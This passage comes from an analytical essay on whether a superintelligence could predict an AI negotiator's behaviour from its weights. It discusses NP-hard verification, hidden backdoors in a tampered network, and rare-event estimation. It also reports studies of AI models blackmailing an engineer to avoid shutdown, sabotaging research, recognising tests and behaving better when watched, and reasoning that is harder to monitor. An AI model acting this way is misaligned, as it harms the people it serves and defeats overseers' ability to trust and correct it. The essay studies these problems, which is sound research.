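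Astra did far better when it could run Python code on the network. It found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and its accuracy did not fall as the networks grew. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. Liu and Yang conclude that the improvement came from computation rather than access to the weights.

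This helps a superintelligence, which has plenty of computing power. But Liu and Yang increased the number of weights without increasing the number of situations. The largest networks had the same 20 inputs as those with 353 weights, and the planted relationships were no more complicated. A trillion weights is also 26 million times as many as 38,401.

The conclusion about access to the weights probably doesn't extend to rare conditions. In another test, a network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, and Astra found this group in all six runs with the tool. The group made up about 4% of patients, or one in 25. If the representative broke its promise only after one message in a trillion, finding one case by random testing would take about a trillion messages. Reading the weights could then reveal something that testing would miss, as with the three extra neurons in the tampered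 network.

### What it costs to print the weights

Kundu measured how many tokens Claude Opus 5.5 needs to read weights printed as text. One Atari network with 13,586 weights took 35,500 to 62,900 tokens, or 2.61 to 4.63 per weight, depending on the number format. The table extends these figures to larger networks at the price Kundu paid, $4 per million input tokens.

| Weights | Tokens | Price of reading them once |
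|---|---|---|
| 13,586 | 35,500 to 62,900 | $0.14 to $0.25 |
| 1 billion | 2.6 to 4.6 billion | $10,000 to $19,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2.6 to 4.6 trillion | $10 million to $19 million |

A superintelligence bargaining over a planet's resources could afford $19 million. But it could do much more with the same computing power by running the representative. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose the representative has n weights, the reader has m weights, and printing takes c tokens per weight. Then:

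Reading the printed weights once: 2m × cn operations

Running the representative on T tokens: 2n × T operations

The two are equal when T = cm, whatever the size of the representative. If the reader also has a trillion weights and c is 2.61, reading the printout once takes as much computation as running the representative on 2.6 trillion tokens, or 2.6 billion messages of 1,000 tokens each. With a reader ten times as large, one reading would take as much computation as running 26 billion messages. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which would add even more when reading such a long text.

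A serious reader would therefore leave the weights in a file and write code to analyse them. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which a program can read in 200 seconds at ten gigabytes per second. The program can multiply matrices, look for copying heads or compute bounds, leaving the reader to interpret the results. Kundu took this approach with the language models, which Claude studied through a Python session.

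Compression could also help. If each row of a weight matrix became a single token, as in the experiments by Kabra and colleagues, a network with a trillion weights and 10,000 numbers in each row would fit into 100 million tokens. But their reader represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so it would have to discard most of each row. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in whole matrices becomes too computationally demanding beyond a few million weights. Compression might preserve the traces of a backdoor, but they have not verified this. They also tested only backdoors triggered by a single token, not by the meaning of a message. This is a serious limitation for a bargain, because a treaty can be broken in many ways, and a breach can be described in many different words.

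### Questions about every input

Code and compression make it easier to search for a defection. Proving that there is none is a different problem, which researchers call verification. For example, we might ask whether any input with a = 1 and b below 0.75 makes a network defect. The tampered network defects at b = 0.43, which anyone can check with one run. The original network never defects in this range, but proving that requires an argument that covers every value of b in the range.

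NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of networks with max(0, …) neurons is NP-complete.

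The proof works by building networks that contain a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a number of switches and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is on, or x₂ is on, or x₃ is off". The question is whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. In a version by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, each condition takes four neurons. For the condition above, with 1 for on and 0 for off, they contribute:

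⅔ [max(0, x₁ − ½) + max(0, x₂ − ½) + max(0, ½ − x₃)] − max(0, (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/3)

| Parts of the condition that are true | First three neurons | Fourth neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Each condition that holds adds exactly one third to the output. If the representative contains such a network for a list of m conditions and defects only when the output reaches m/3, then finding out whether it ever defects means solving the puzzle. Setting a switch halfway doesn't help, because Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. There are about 10³⁰ ways to set 100 switches to 0 or 1.

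Small networks can be just as hard to verify. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification remains hard with a single hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide, even when the input is a single number between 0 and 1. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even estimating the worst-case output of such narrow networks to within a fixed error is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the non-linear steps. Without them, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers can solve quickly.

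### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some results about verification went further than NP-hardness. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) concluded that simple methods of enumerating cases are essentially optimal for several verification problems, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables (the switches in the puzzle).

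OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the claim of optimality has lost its support. The NP-hardness results still stand because they don't depend on the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker assumption from 1990. This assumption allows the new algorithms but rules out any that solve a puzzle of length L in only about 2^(L^0.99) steps, or the same with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. Many older lower bounds still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

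The new algorithms would not help a superintelligence verify the representative. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a puzzle has to be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, a puzzle with only as many conditions as variables would need about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence might find better algorithms, though.

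Whether P equals NP is still an open question. If they are equal, there is a method that can verify every network in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), proving the kind of lower bound that would separate them is far beyond current techniques.

### Hard for some networks

If P and NP are different, no method can quickly verify every network. But a network trained to negotiate, like the representative, may be much easier to verify than the artificial puzzle networks. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks designed to warn aircraft about collisions, each with 300 neurons. For example, they showed that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method assumes that a neuron is on or off only when it has to, and it could ignore many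 of the neurons, so it examined far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

However, the hard cases don't depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian added random noise, typically about 0.0005 in size, to every weight of the puzzle networks, whose weights are at most 1. For the puzzles used in the proof, the correct answer stays the same with more than 99.96% probability. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, so the theory doesn't settle the representative's case.

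Verifiers can also trade completeness for speed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which may need exponential time, from incomplete ones, which are fast but sometimes inconclusive.

The tampered network shows how this happens. With a = 1 and b between 0.5 and 0.6, it cooperates, because its three extra neurons cancel out. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds contributions of 80 to 180, −340 to −140 and 60 to 160. These bounds allow any total from −200 to 200, so the verifier can't rule out a defection. Cutting the range of b into 400 equal pieces makes the bounds tight enough to rule it out. But if ten inputs each needed 400 pieces, there would be about 10²⁶ combinations.

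A verifier that checks the on-off pattern needs only one case, because all three neurons are on throughout the range and their sum is zero. Choosing cases well can therefore save a lot of work. But unless P equals NP, no rule for choosing cases works quickly on every network.

Under cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have conditional behaviour that even a much stronger reader with the weights cannot find. Kabra and colleagues trace this limit to a 2024 paper by Draguns and colleagues. Builders who want their representative to be legible would avoid such designs, but they would also have to convince the superintelligence that they had avoided them.

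### The part that decides the deal

A bargain requires much less than a proof about every input. With the usual payoffs, the reader's predictions have to be correct about 71% of the time. Suppose the superintelligence runs its copy in N situations, chosen at random from those that might arise in the bargain, and the copy keeps its promise every time. If the true rate of broken promises were 3/N, the copy would have only about a 5% chance of keeping all N. So 300 successes with no failures are good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

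Because the number of weights doesn't appear in this calculation, a representative with a trillion weights needs no more tests than one with a thousand, although each test takes more computation. For the trillion-weight representative, 300 tests of 1,000 tokens each take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of what a reader of the same size would need to read the printed weights. But the tests give little evidence about situations unlike those in the sample, and they can easily miss a rare exception.

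The superintelligence could look for exceptions by concentrating on the weights that affect the deal and ignoring what the representative has learned about cooking or medieval history. Kabra and colleagues think answering targeted questions about weights is vastly simpler than simulating the whole network. Liu and Yang wrote a script that found the women farmers in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. They knew what kind of group to look for, and a superintelligence might likewise know which kinds of betrayal would hurt it most.

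Editing experiments suggest that a small share of a model's weights can control a behaviour. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of space. Kundu recounts that Takehi and co-authors had Astra trace this to one direction in two of the model's layers. By changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, Astra raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) describes an edit to a robot's network of 3.6 billion weights, in which changing 65 rows of the input layer raised the robot's success rate on reworded instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%.

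But a behaviour may also depend on weights other than the ones that can be edited to change it. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) treats the same repetition in Qwen by changing 4,096 weights in the first three layers, or only 140 in its smallest edit. In Kundu's replication, Claude improved the model by adjusting its output instead. These edits act in three different places. Someone who found the weights that make the representative retaliate could likewise miss others that sometimes stop it. Reading a small part of the network may be enough to predict its usual behaviour, but any of the remaining weights might contribute to an exception.

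The builders could make this easier by having a small, separate network make the final decision. Crayton's state machines suggest that a reader could recover the whole rule of a network with about a thousand weights. The superintelligence would also have to check that the rest of the representative cannot act except through this network.

The small network would still need two inputs from the large one: whether the superintelligence has bound itself, and how often it has broken past agreements. If either were wrong, the representative could break its promise even though the small network followed its rule perfectly. The superintelligence would only need to predict these two inputs instead of everything the representative might do, and it could test them on cases where it knows the right answer. But they would depend on a trillion weights and on whatever messages the representative receives.

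## Novel inputs: behaviour in a bargain the network has never met

A negotiation with a superintelligence would be new to the representative in almost every respect. Its builders could have it practise against people, companies and weaker AIs, but not against a superintelligence, and they would have no earlier deal of this size to copy. The bargain would also happen only once, so the reader couldn't use an earlier attempt to correct its predictions.

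Conditional commitments make this worse, because the representative never has to carry out a threat that works. The superintelligence would then rely on a response that nobody has observed outside testing.

The reader's simplified account of the weights can also be less reliable on novel inputs. For example, a sparse autoencoder learns its list of features from ordinary text, so the list may omit a direction that matters only in a bargain over most of a planet's resources.

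### What the reader has to know besides the weights

The superintelligence writes its own messages, so it knows that part of the input. It may not know the representative's private instructions, memory notes or tool results, such as a satellite image of a factory. If the humans rewrite the instructions an hour before the talks, a perfect reader of the weights would know how the representative responds to any instructions, but not which instructions it has.

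Random sampling also limits prediction. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and most deployed systems then use those probabilities to draw one at random. If the representative cooperates in 90% of draws, no reader can predict the outcome with more than 90% accuracy unless it also knows the random numbers used. That accuracy is enough for the usual payoffs, but not if a surprise attack is worth far more than peace. The builders can avoid the problem by always choosing the most likely token, although small differences in how hardware rounds numbers may still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

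The representative's own reasoning also becomes part of its input. Each token it writes goes back in before it writes the next one, so a decision reached after 10,000 tokens of reasoning depends on 10,000 tokens that didn't exist when the offer arrived. A reader that predicts each token correctly 99.9% of the time has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of predicting the whole text. The reader only has to predict the decision, which may be the same across many lines of reasoning, but it needs grounds for expecting that.

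Written reasoning from rehearsals could supply such grounds if it showed why the network decides as it does, but it may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

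### One sentence can change the answer

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

Goel and colleagues traced much of the drop to one internal feature connected with refusal. Together with features that detect harm, it reduces the model's attention to the correct answer. When they pushed the activations away from this feature, accuracy rose to 93%. So a large change in behaviour can have a compact cause that a reader could find. But they looked for the cause after seeing the behaviour, and someone who had studied only the plain questions would have had little reason to look for it.

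A model can also apply a rule less strictly when the rule is one of many. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether an AI's response broke a rule, first showing them the rule alone and then as part of a larger set. In one response, an AI encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

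In nearly all the inconsistent cases, the models were more lenient with the larger set, and every model that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the set grew. Prompting for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. The models were judging others' responses, not keeping their own promises. Still, a representative with a long treaty in its instructions might overlook breaches that it would punish if given only the relevant clause. A reader who tested the clauses separately would then overestimate its strictness.

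### Two networks that pass the same tests

Suppose a representative has to accept or reject a division of resources. It receives u, the number of units humans would get, and v, the number the superintelligence would keep. Here are two networks that could do the job, each of which accepts if y is above zero:

Share network: y = 0.7u − 0.3v

Amount network: y = u − 30

The share network accepts if humans get more than 30% of the total. The amount network accepts if they get more than 30 units.

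In every rehearsal, the two sides divide exactly 100 units, so v = 100 − u. Substituting this into the share network's formula gives 0.7u − 30 + 0.3u, which is u − 30. The networks therefore produce the same y for every rehearsed offer, and no number of further rehearsals would reveal a difference between them.

| Total | Humans get | Superintelligence keeps | Share network | Amount network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
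| 100 | 20 | 80 | −10, reject | −10, reject |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20, accept | 20, accept |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −200, reject | 70, accept |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 8, accept | −10, reject |

If the real bargain is about 1,000 units and the superintelligence offers 100, one network takes the deal and the other may go to war over it. Training can't favour either one, because it works by correcting errors and both make the same errors on 100-unit deals. Which network the builders get may depend on the random starting weights, and they may not know which one they have.

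Anyone who reads these weights can see the difference immediately, since the amount network ignores v. This is the best case for weight reading over testing. But a reader of a large network would have to rely on a simplified account, and "accepts if humans get more than 30" passes every check on 100-unit deals for both networks. The reader could try other totals on its copy if it thought to. That is easy with two inputs, but a real bargain would differ from the rehearsals in thousands of ways at once.

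### How far training carries

Anthropic has run into a similar problem with real models. In earlier research, it placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, and they sometimes behaved harmfully, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training stop this and whether the improvement carries over to other situations. They mostly retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how often the models blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

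The first training set, about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, reduced Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these, totalling 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of 3 million tokens did equally well, although its examples were quite unlike the test. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

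Two of Anthropic's released models resemble the share and amount networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them, scored 0% on these tests. But in situations very different from the training examples, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A superintelligence that knew only the scores on the dilemmas would have expected the two models to be about equally trustworthy.

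Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training covers a situation poorly, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text. This explanation could help a reader make forecasts. Much of the text about AIs in dramatic situations is science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly. Two findings support the explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

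Negotiations between superintelligences and humanity's AI champion also occur mainly in science fiction. If the explanation is right, someone reading the weights of a poorly prepared representative should ask how such stories usually go. Better preparation might lead the representative to follow principles that apply to unfamiliar situations instead, which would make its behaviour easier to predict. But Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict the methods' effects in new settings.

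Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues similarly had to try many versions of their training data to find some that generalised well. Someone reading the weights therefore can't assume that a disposition is broad because the builders intended it to be.

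### When the network recognises a test

A rehearsal may also mislead because the network detects that it is a rehearsal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on some tests that it recognised as tests. Researchers at Anthropic then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting one from them. The rate rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

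This is one of the closest things to an interpretability forecast about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers wanted to know how the model would act in a situation it treated as real. Their tests couldn't provide one, so they estimated its behaviour by changing its internal state. The estimate could be wrong, because steering may put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. So the tests helped to rank models but didn't show how often any one of them would misbehave, which is what the superintelligence needs to know about one particular representative.

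A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for these suspicions with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild them from the description. The copies train together until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases by other means.

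The superintelligence could avoid the problem if it knew the real input exactly. A copy that receives the same input as the representative can't tell that it is a copy, and it gives the same answer apart from random draws. But if the superintelligence has to guess at the private instructions or invent a satellite image, the problem remains, because the copy might notice a flaw in the made-up input.

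Researchers still mostly can't forecast a model's behaviour from its internals alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting behaviour in novel situations as an open problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that we can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that developers didn't intend, because we don't understand the mechanisms inside the models.

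### Estimating behaviour without waiting for it

A reader could estimate how often the representative would break its promise across all the situations that might arise, instead of predicting each answer. Ordinary sampling is slow if breaches are rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that reliably estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples.

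*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of shortcut for estimating how often small language models produce a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, draws them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for this afterwards. If a breach happens on one input in a billion and the search makes such inputs a million times more common, about one draw in a thousand shows a breach, and each counts as a millionth of a breach. Activation extrapolation records the scores the model gives its possible outputs on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often the rare output would score highest.

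Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. Its weakness in a bargain is that it has to find inputs that trigger the breach, and if the trigger is a secret password, the search may never find it.

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since turned to estimating a network's behaviour from its structure, without random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysing the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

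The estimate in this example holds only if the three conditions are independent. If they had a common cause, they could all occur together once in a million cases, a trillion times as often as estimated. An unprecedented bargain might be such a cause.

For a real network, ARC wants to follow a whole range of inputs through the layers at once. One of its methods, covariance propagation, describes the activations in each layer by their averages, their variances (a measure of spread) and the correlations between them, and treats each layer as if it followed a bell curve. It works like this on a small network that retaliates when y is above 3:

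h₁ = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

1. Describe the inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary independently, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1.
2. Work out the sums inside the brackets. Both have average 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. They are uncorrelated, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.
3. Apply max(0, …), which turns the negative half of each curve into zeros. This leaves h₁ and h₂ with an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34 each.
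4. Add them. The average of y is 0.80 and its variance is 0.68.
5. Treat y as a bell curve and calculate the share of it above 3, which is about 0.4%.

Nobody has run the network on any input. The average of 0.80 is correct, but the network retaliates on about 1.8% of inputs, over four times the estimate, because high values of y are more common than on a bell curve with the same average and variance. A related method, cumulant propagation, reduces such errors by tracking more numbers that describe the curve's shape. Even so, a few hundred ordinary samples would usually have given a better answer here than the five steps did, so matching the accuracy of sampling is already difficult.

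ARC reached that goal in 2026 for simple layered networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of these networks, and its estimates are more accurate than sampling when the networks are wide. The post compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, where one proves a statement for the simplest case and then extends it step by step. ARC has not yet extended the result to trained networks and expects that to be much harder.

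ARC conjectures that the extension is possible for any network. According to its "matching sampling principle", every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. If there is time to run the network N times, the algorithm's typical error should be at most the standard deviation of the output divided by √N. If the representative cooperates half the time and N is 10,000, that limit is half a percentage point. The explanation would be in a formal language and might make no sense to a human.

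If an explanation only had to give the average, it could simply state it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and requires good estimates for a randomly chosen c. This fits the bargain well if c is an offer the superintelligence is considering and x is everything it doesn't know, such as the private instructions. The estimate is then the probability that the representative accepts that offer.

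But the superintelligence wouldn't choose c at random. Suppose it compares 1,000 offers, each of which the representative would accept with a probability of 70%, and the estimates of that probability are typically off by 5 percentage points. The highest estimate would be around 86%. By picking the offer that looks best, the superintelligence tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. It can check its choice with fresh runs of the copy if it can supply realistic values of x.

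Someone also has to find an explanation. ARC hopes to build it during training by following the network's structure as it develops, using about as much compute as the training itself. The superintelligence has only the finished weights, but the builders could construct the explanation and hand it over with them. This would be another way to make the representative legible, as long as the superintelligence could check that the explanation was right.

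In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes how far researchers are from predicting a network's behaviour by reading its weights. They can measure how many random mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves by testing it, but nobody can derive that number from how the model works. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

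With a successful explanation of a network, researchers could forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the explanation would include the reason for the network's good behaviour and not just a record of it. Christiano gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The model is always truthful during training, but the explanation would show that its honesty depends on that belief.

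### Predictions made aloud

Even a perfect understanding of a network doesn't help the reader predict it if the network receives the prediction and does the opposite. Suppose the reader announces its prediction before the representative acts, and the network receives it as an input g, which is 1 for "you will cooperate" and 0 for "you will defect". Take the network y = 0.5 − g, which cooperates if y is above zero and defects otherwise. Announcing cooperation makes y −0.5, so the network defects, and announcing defection makes y 0.5, so it cooperates. Both announcements are wrong, even though the network contains only two numbers and is easy to understand.

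Alan Turing used a similar reversal in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. In the bargain, the problem disappears if the reader doesn't reveal its prediction to the network. If the network receives g = 0 when no prediction arrives, the reader can correctly predict that the network will cooperate and write this in a sealed envelope.

A cleverer network might try to work out the secret prediction and do the opposite. The network and the reader can't both always succeed, because the network's action would then have to both match the prediction and differ from it. To win, the network would have to reproduce the reasoning of a superintelligence.

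Announcing a probability makes a correct public prediction possible again in some cases. If the reader announces a probability p of cooperation and the network then cooperates with probability 1 − p, the announcement p = 50% is correct, though too uncertain to base a deal on. More generally, if the network's probability of cooperating changes continuously with p, at least one announcement must be correct, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the announced and actual probabilities are equal.

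Being contrary would also be a bad strategy for the representative. The superintelligence could announce "you will defect", which would make the network cooperate, and then defect itself. The superintelligence would get 5 and the representative would get 0.

Most difficulties with novel inputs come from limits in the reader's method or computing power. The weights and the input together determine how a network responds to an offer unlike any in training, so the response is predictable in principle. By contrast, no reader can predict a truly random draw or an instruction it has no information about, and nobody can correctly announce a prediction to a network that always does the opposite.

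A well-designed commitment can avoid the contrary network's problem altogether. The table compares three rules for responding to an announced prediction.

| Rule | Hears "you will cooperate" | Hears "you will defect" | Correct announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | defects | cooperates | neither |
| Compliant | cooperates | defects | either |
| Indifferent to predictions | cooperates | cooperates | "you will cooperate" |

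"I cooperate if you do" can turn into the compliant rule. If the superintelligence cooperates exactly when it predicts cooperation, and the representative does whatever the superintelligence does, then a prediction of either cooperation or defection would come true. Two FairBots resolve this ambiguity through Löb's theorem. A simpler solution is for the superintelligence to commit first, so that the representative responds to a fact instead of a forecast. The six-weight network works this way because neither of its inputs is a prediction. Its answer is the same whatever anyone has predicted, so the superintelligence can announce that answer without changing it.

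A representative that negotiates in ordinary language can't shut out predictions so easily, because the superintelligence can put one in any message. The builders could train the representative to give the same answer with or without a prediction. The superintelligence could test this on its copy, but would have to try many wordings, given how much a single added sentence changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers.

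## Whether a stronger system would find a weaker one easy to read

Superposition, scale and novel inputs make it hard for human researchers and today's language models to predict an AI's behavior from its weights, but a superintelligence might be so much better at this that they hardly matter. More precisely, the claim is that a reader far more capable than the representative can use its weights to predict its answer to any offer, accurately enough for a deal and without more effort than the deal is worth.

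"More capable" can mean more computing power, a better theory of how minds work, or more experience with similar networks. These help with different problems, and a system may have one without the others.

### Three kinds of strength

With a million times as much computing power, the superintelligence can run a million times as many tests on its copy of the representative, and so find exceptions that are a million times rarer. The extra power helps much less with exhaustive search. In the networks that contain a logic puzzle, every extra switch doubles the number of settings to try. Twenty doublings come to about a million, so a million times more computing power only allows for 20 more switches.

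A better theory can make the search unnecessary. In the tampered network, checking the on-off pattern reduced 400 cases to one. Theory can also help a system decide what to look for. For example, GPT-6 Astra used a method from the research literature to locate the copying heads in small language models. Goworek and colleagues note that nobody had mentioned the method to it.

Training a system to read weights helps most with familiar kinds of network. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Girish Kumar and Najan, 2026) tested a simple statistical model that estimated the accuracy of image classifiers from summary statistics of their weights. The 60 classifiers were of four types, which differ in the non-linear step their neurons use. When the model's training included all four types, its estimates were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for always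 guessing the mean. When it was tested on a type left out of its training, its estimates were off by 19.4 points, worse than the 15.3 for guessing the mean.

Experience with the wrong networks can therefore be worse than no experience. Ahmed found something similar with Claude Opus 5.5, which mistook a network that classifies handwritten Japanese characters for one that classifies handwritten digits, which are much better known.

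### Advantages of the stronger side

A superintelligence may already know the algorithms that the representative uses. If part of the network compares two payoffs or counts breaches of a treaty, recognising that procedure takes far less work than deriving it from the weights.

The stronger system can also experiment on its copy of the weaker one. It can switch off a component, change a single weight, or retrain the copy in small steps and observe which promises change first. The way the copy changes may show what the original promise depended on, even though a retrained copy is no longer the network that will act.

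The superintelligence could use the same computing power to train thousands of smaller models similar to the representative, give some of them treacherous policies, and practise identifying which ones have them. The small reader that Kabra and colleagues trained learned to simulate unfamiliar networks through this kind of practice. But a full-size model would take about as much computing power to train as the representative did, and the superintelligence would have to know how the representative's builders trained it.

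Shared ancestry could also help a stronger system read a weaker one. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AIs built from many of the same modules may understand each other's workings better than unrelated AIs do. Successive models from one company may already be related in this way. Goworek and colleagues sent the same twelve texts to several models and found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra divided them into identical numbers of tokens. Three generations of Claude Opus also matched one another. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that each company kept training the same underlying model. If the superintelligence came from the same line as the representative, parts of the two might still match. A rival from a different line would lack this advantage. The essay suggests that humans could even be better at making credible commitments than AIs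 with separate origins, because humans share an evolutionary history.

### Do good reasoners think alike?

A more ambitious argument holds that any two sufficiently good reasoners will be able to predict each other, whatever their origins:

1. In a given situation, and for given goals, some action is best.
2. Becoming a better reasoner means finding that action more reliably.
3. The facts are the same for everyone, so the methods of better reasoners become more alike.
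4. A good reasoner can therefore predict another by consulting its own reasoning.

The first step is plausible for arithmetic but doubtful for bargaining. The best choice between demanding 50 units and demanding 70 depends on what the other side will demand. Several combinations of demands may be stable, so two flawless reasoners could settle on different ones.

The third step moves too quickly from shared answers to shared methods. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different procedures. The difference doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict the sorted list, but that prediction doesn't involve reading the program. In a bargain, a reader that predicts whatever a good reasoner would do makes the same prediction for a representative that keeps its word and one that doesn't, so neither representative has a reason to cooperate.

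Even if every step held, the argument would apply to two strong reasoners, and the representative is the weaker party. Suppose it finds the best action 80% of the time. A reader that always predicts the best action will be right 80% of the time. To do better, it has to predict the representative's particular mistakes, which is hard because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers. Writers generally use the argument to explain why superintelligences would make deals with each other and leave out humans, whose reasoning they don't share. By the same logic, a superintelligence should find the representative harder to predict than it would find an equal.

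A system can also beat an opponent without being able to predict it. A chess program can defeat a beginner every time without knowing which blunder the beginner will make, because it only has to respond well afterwards. The superintelligence might outmanoeuvre the representative in the same way, but to rely on a conditional commitment, it has to predict the representative's response before it moves.

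### Humans and the 302-neuron worm

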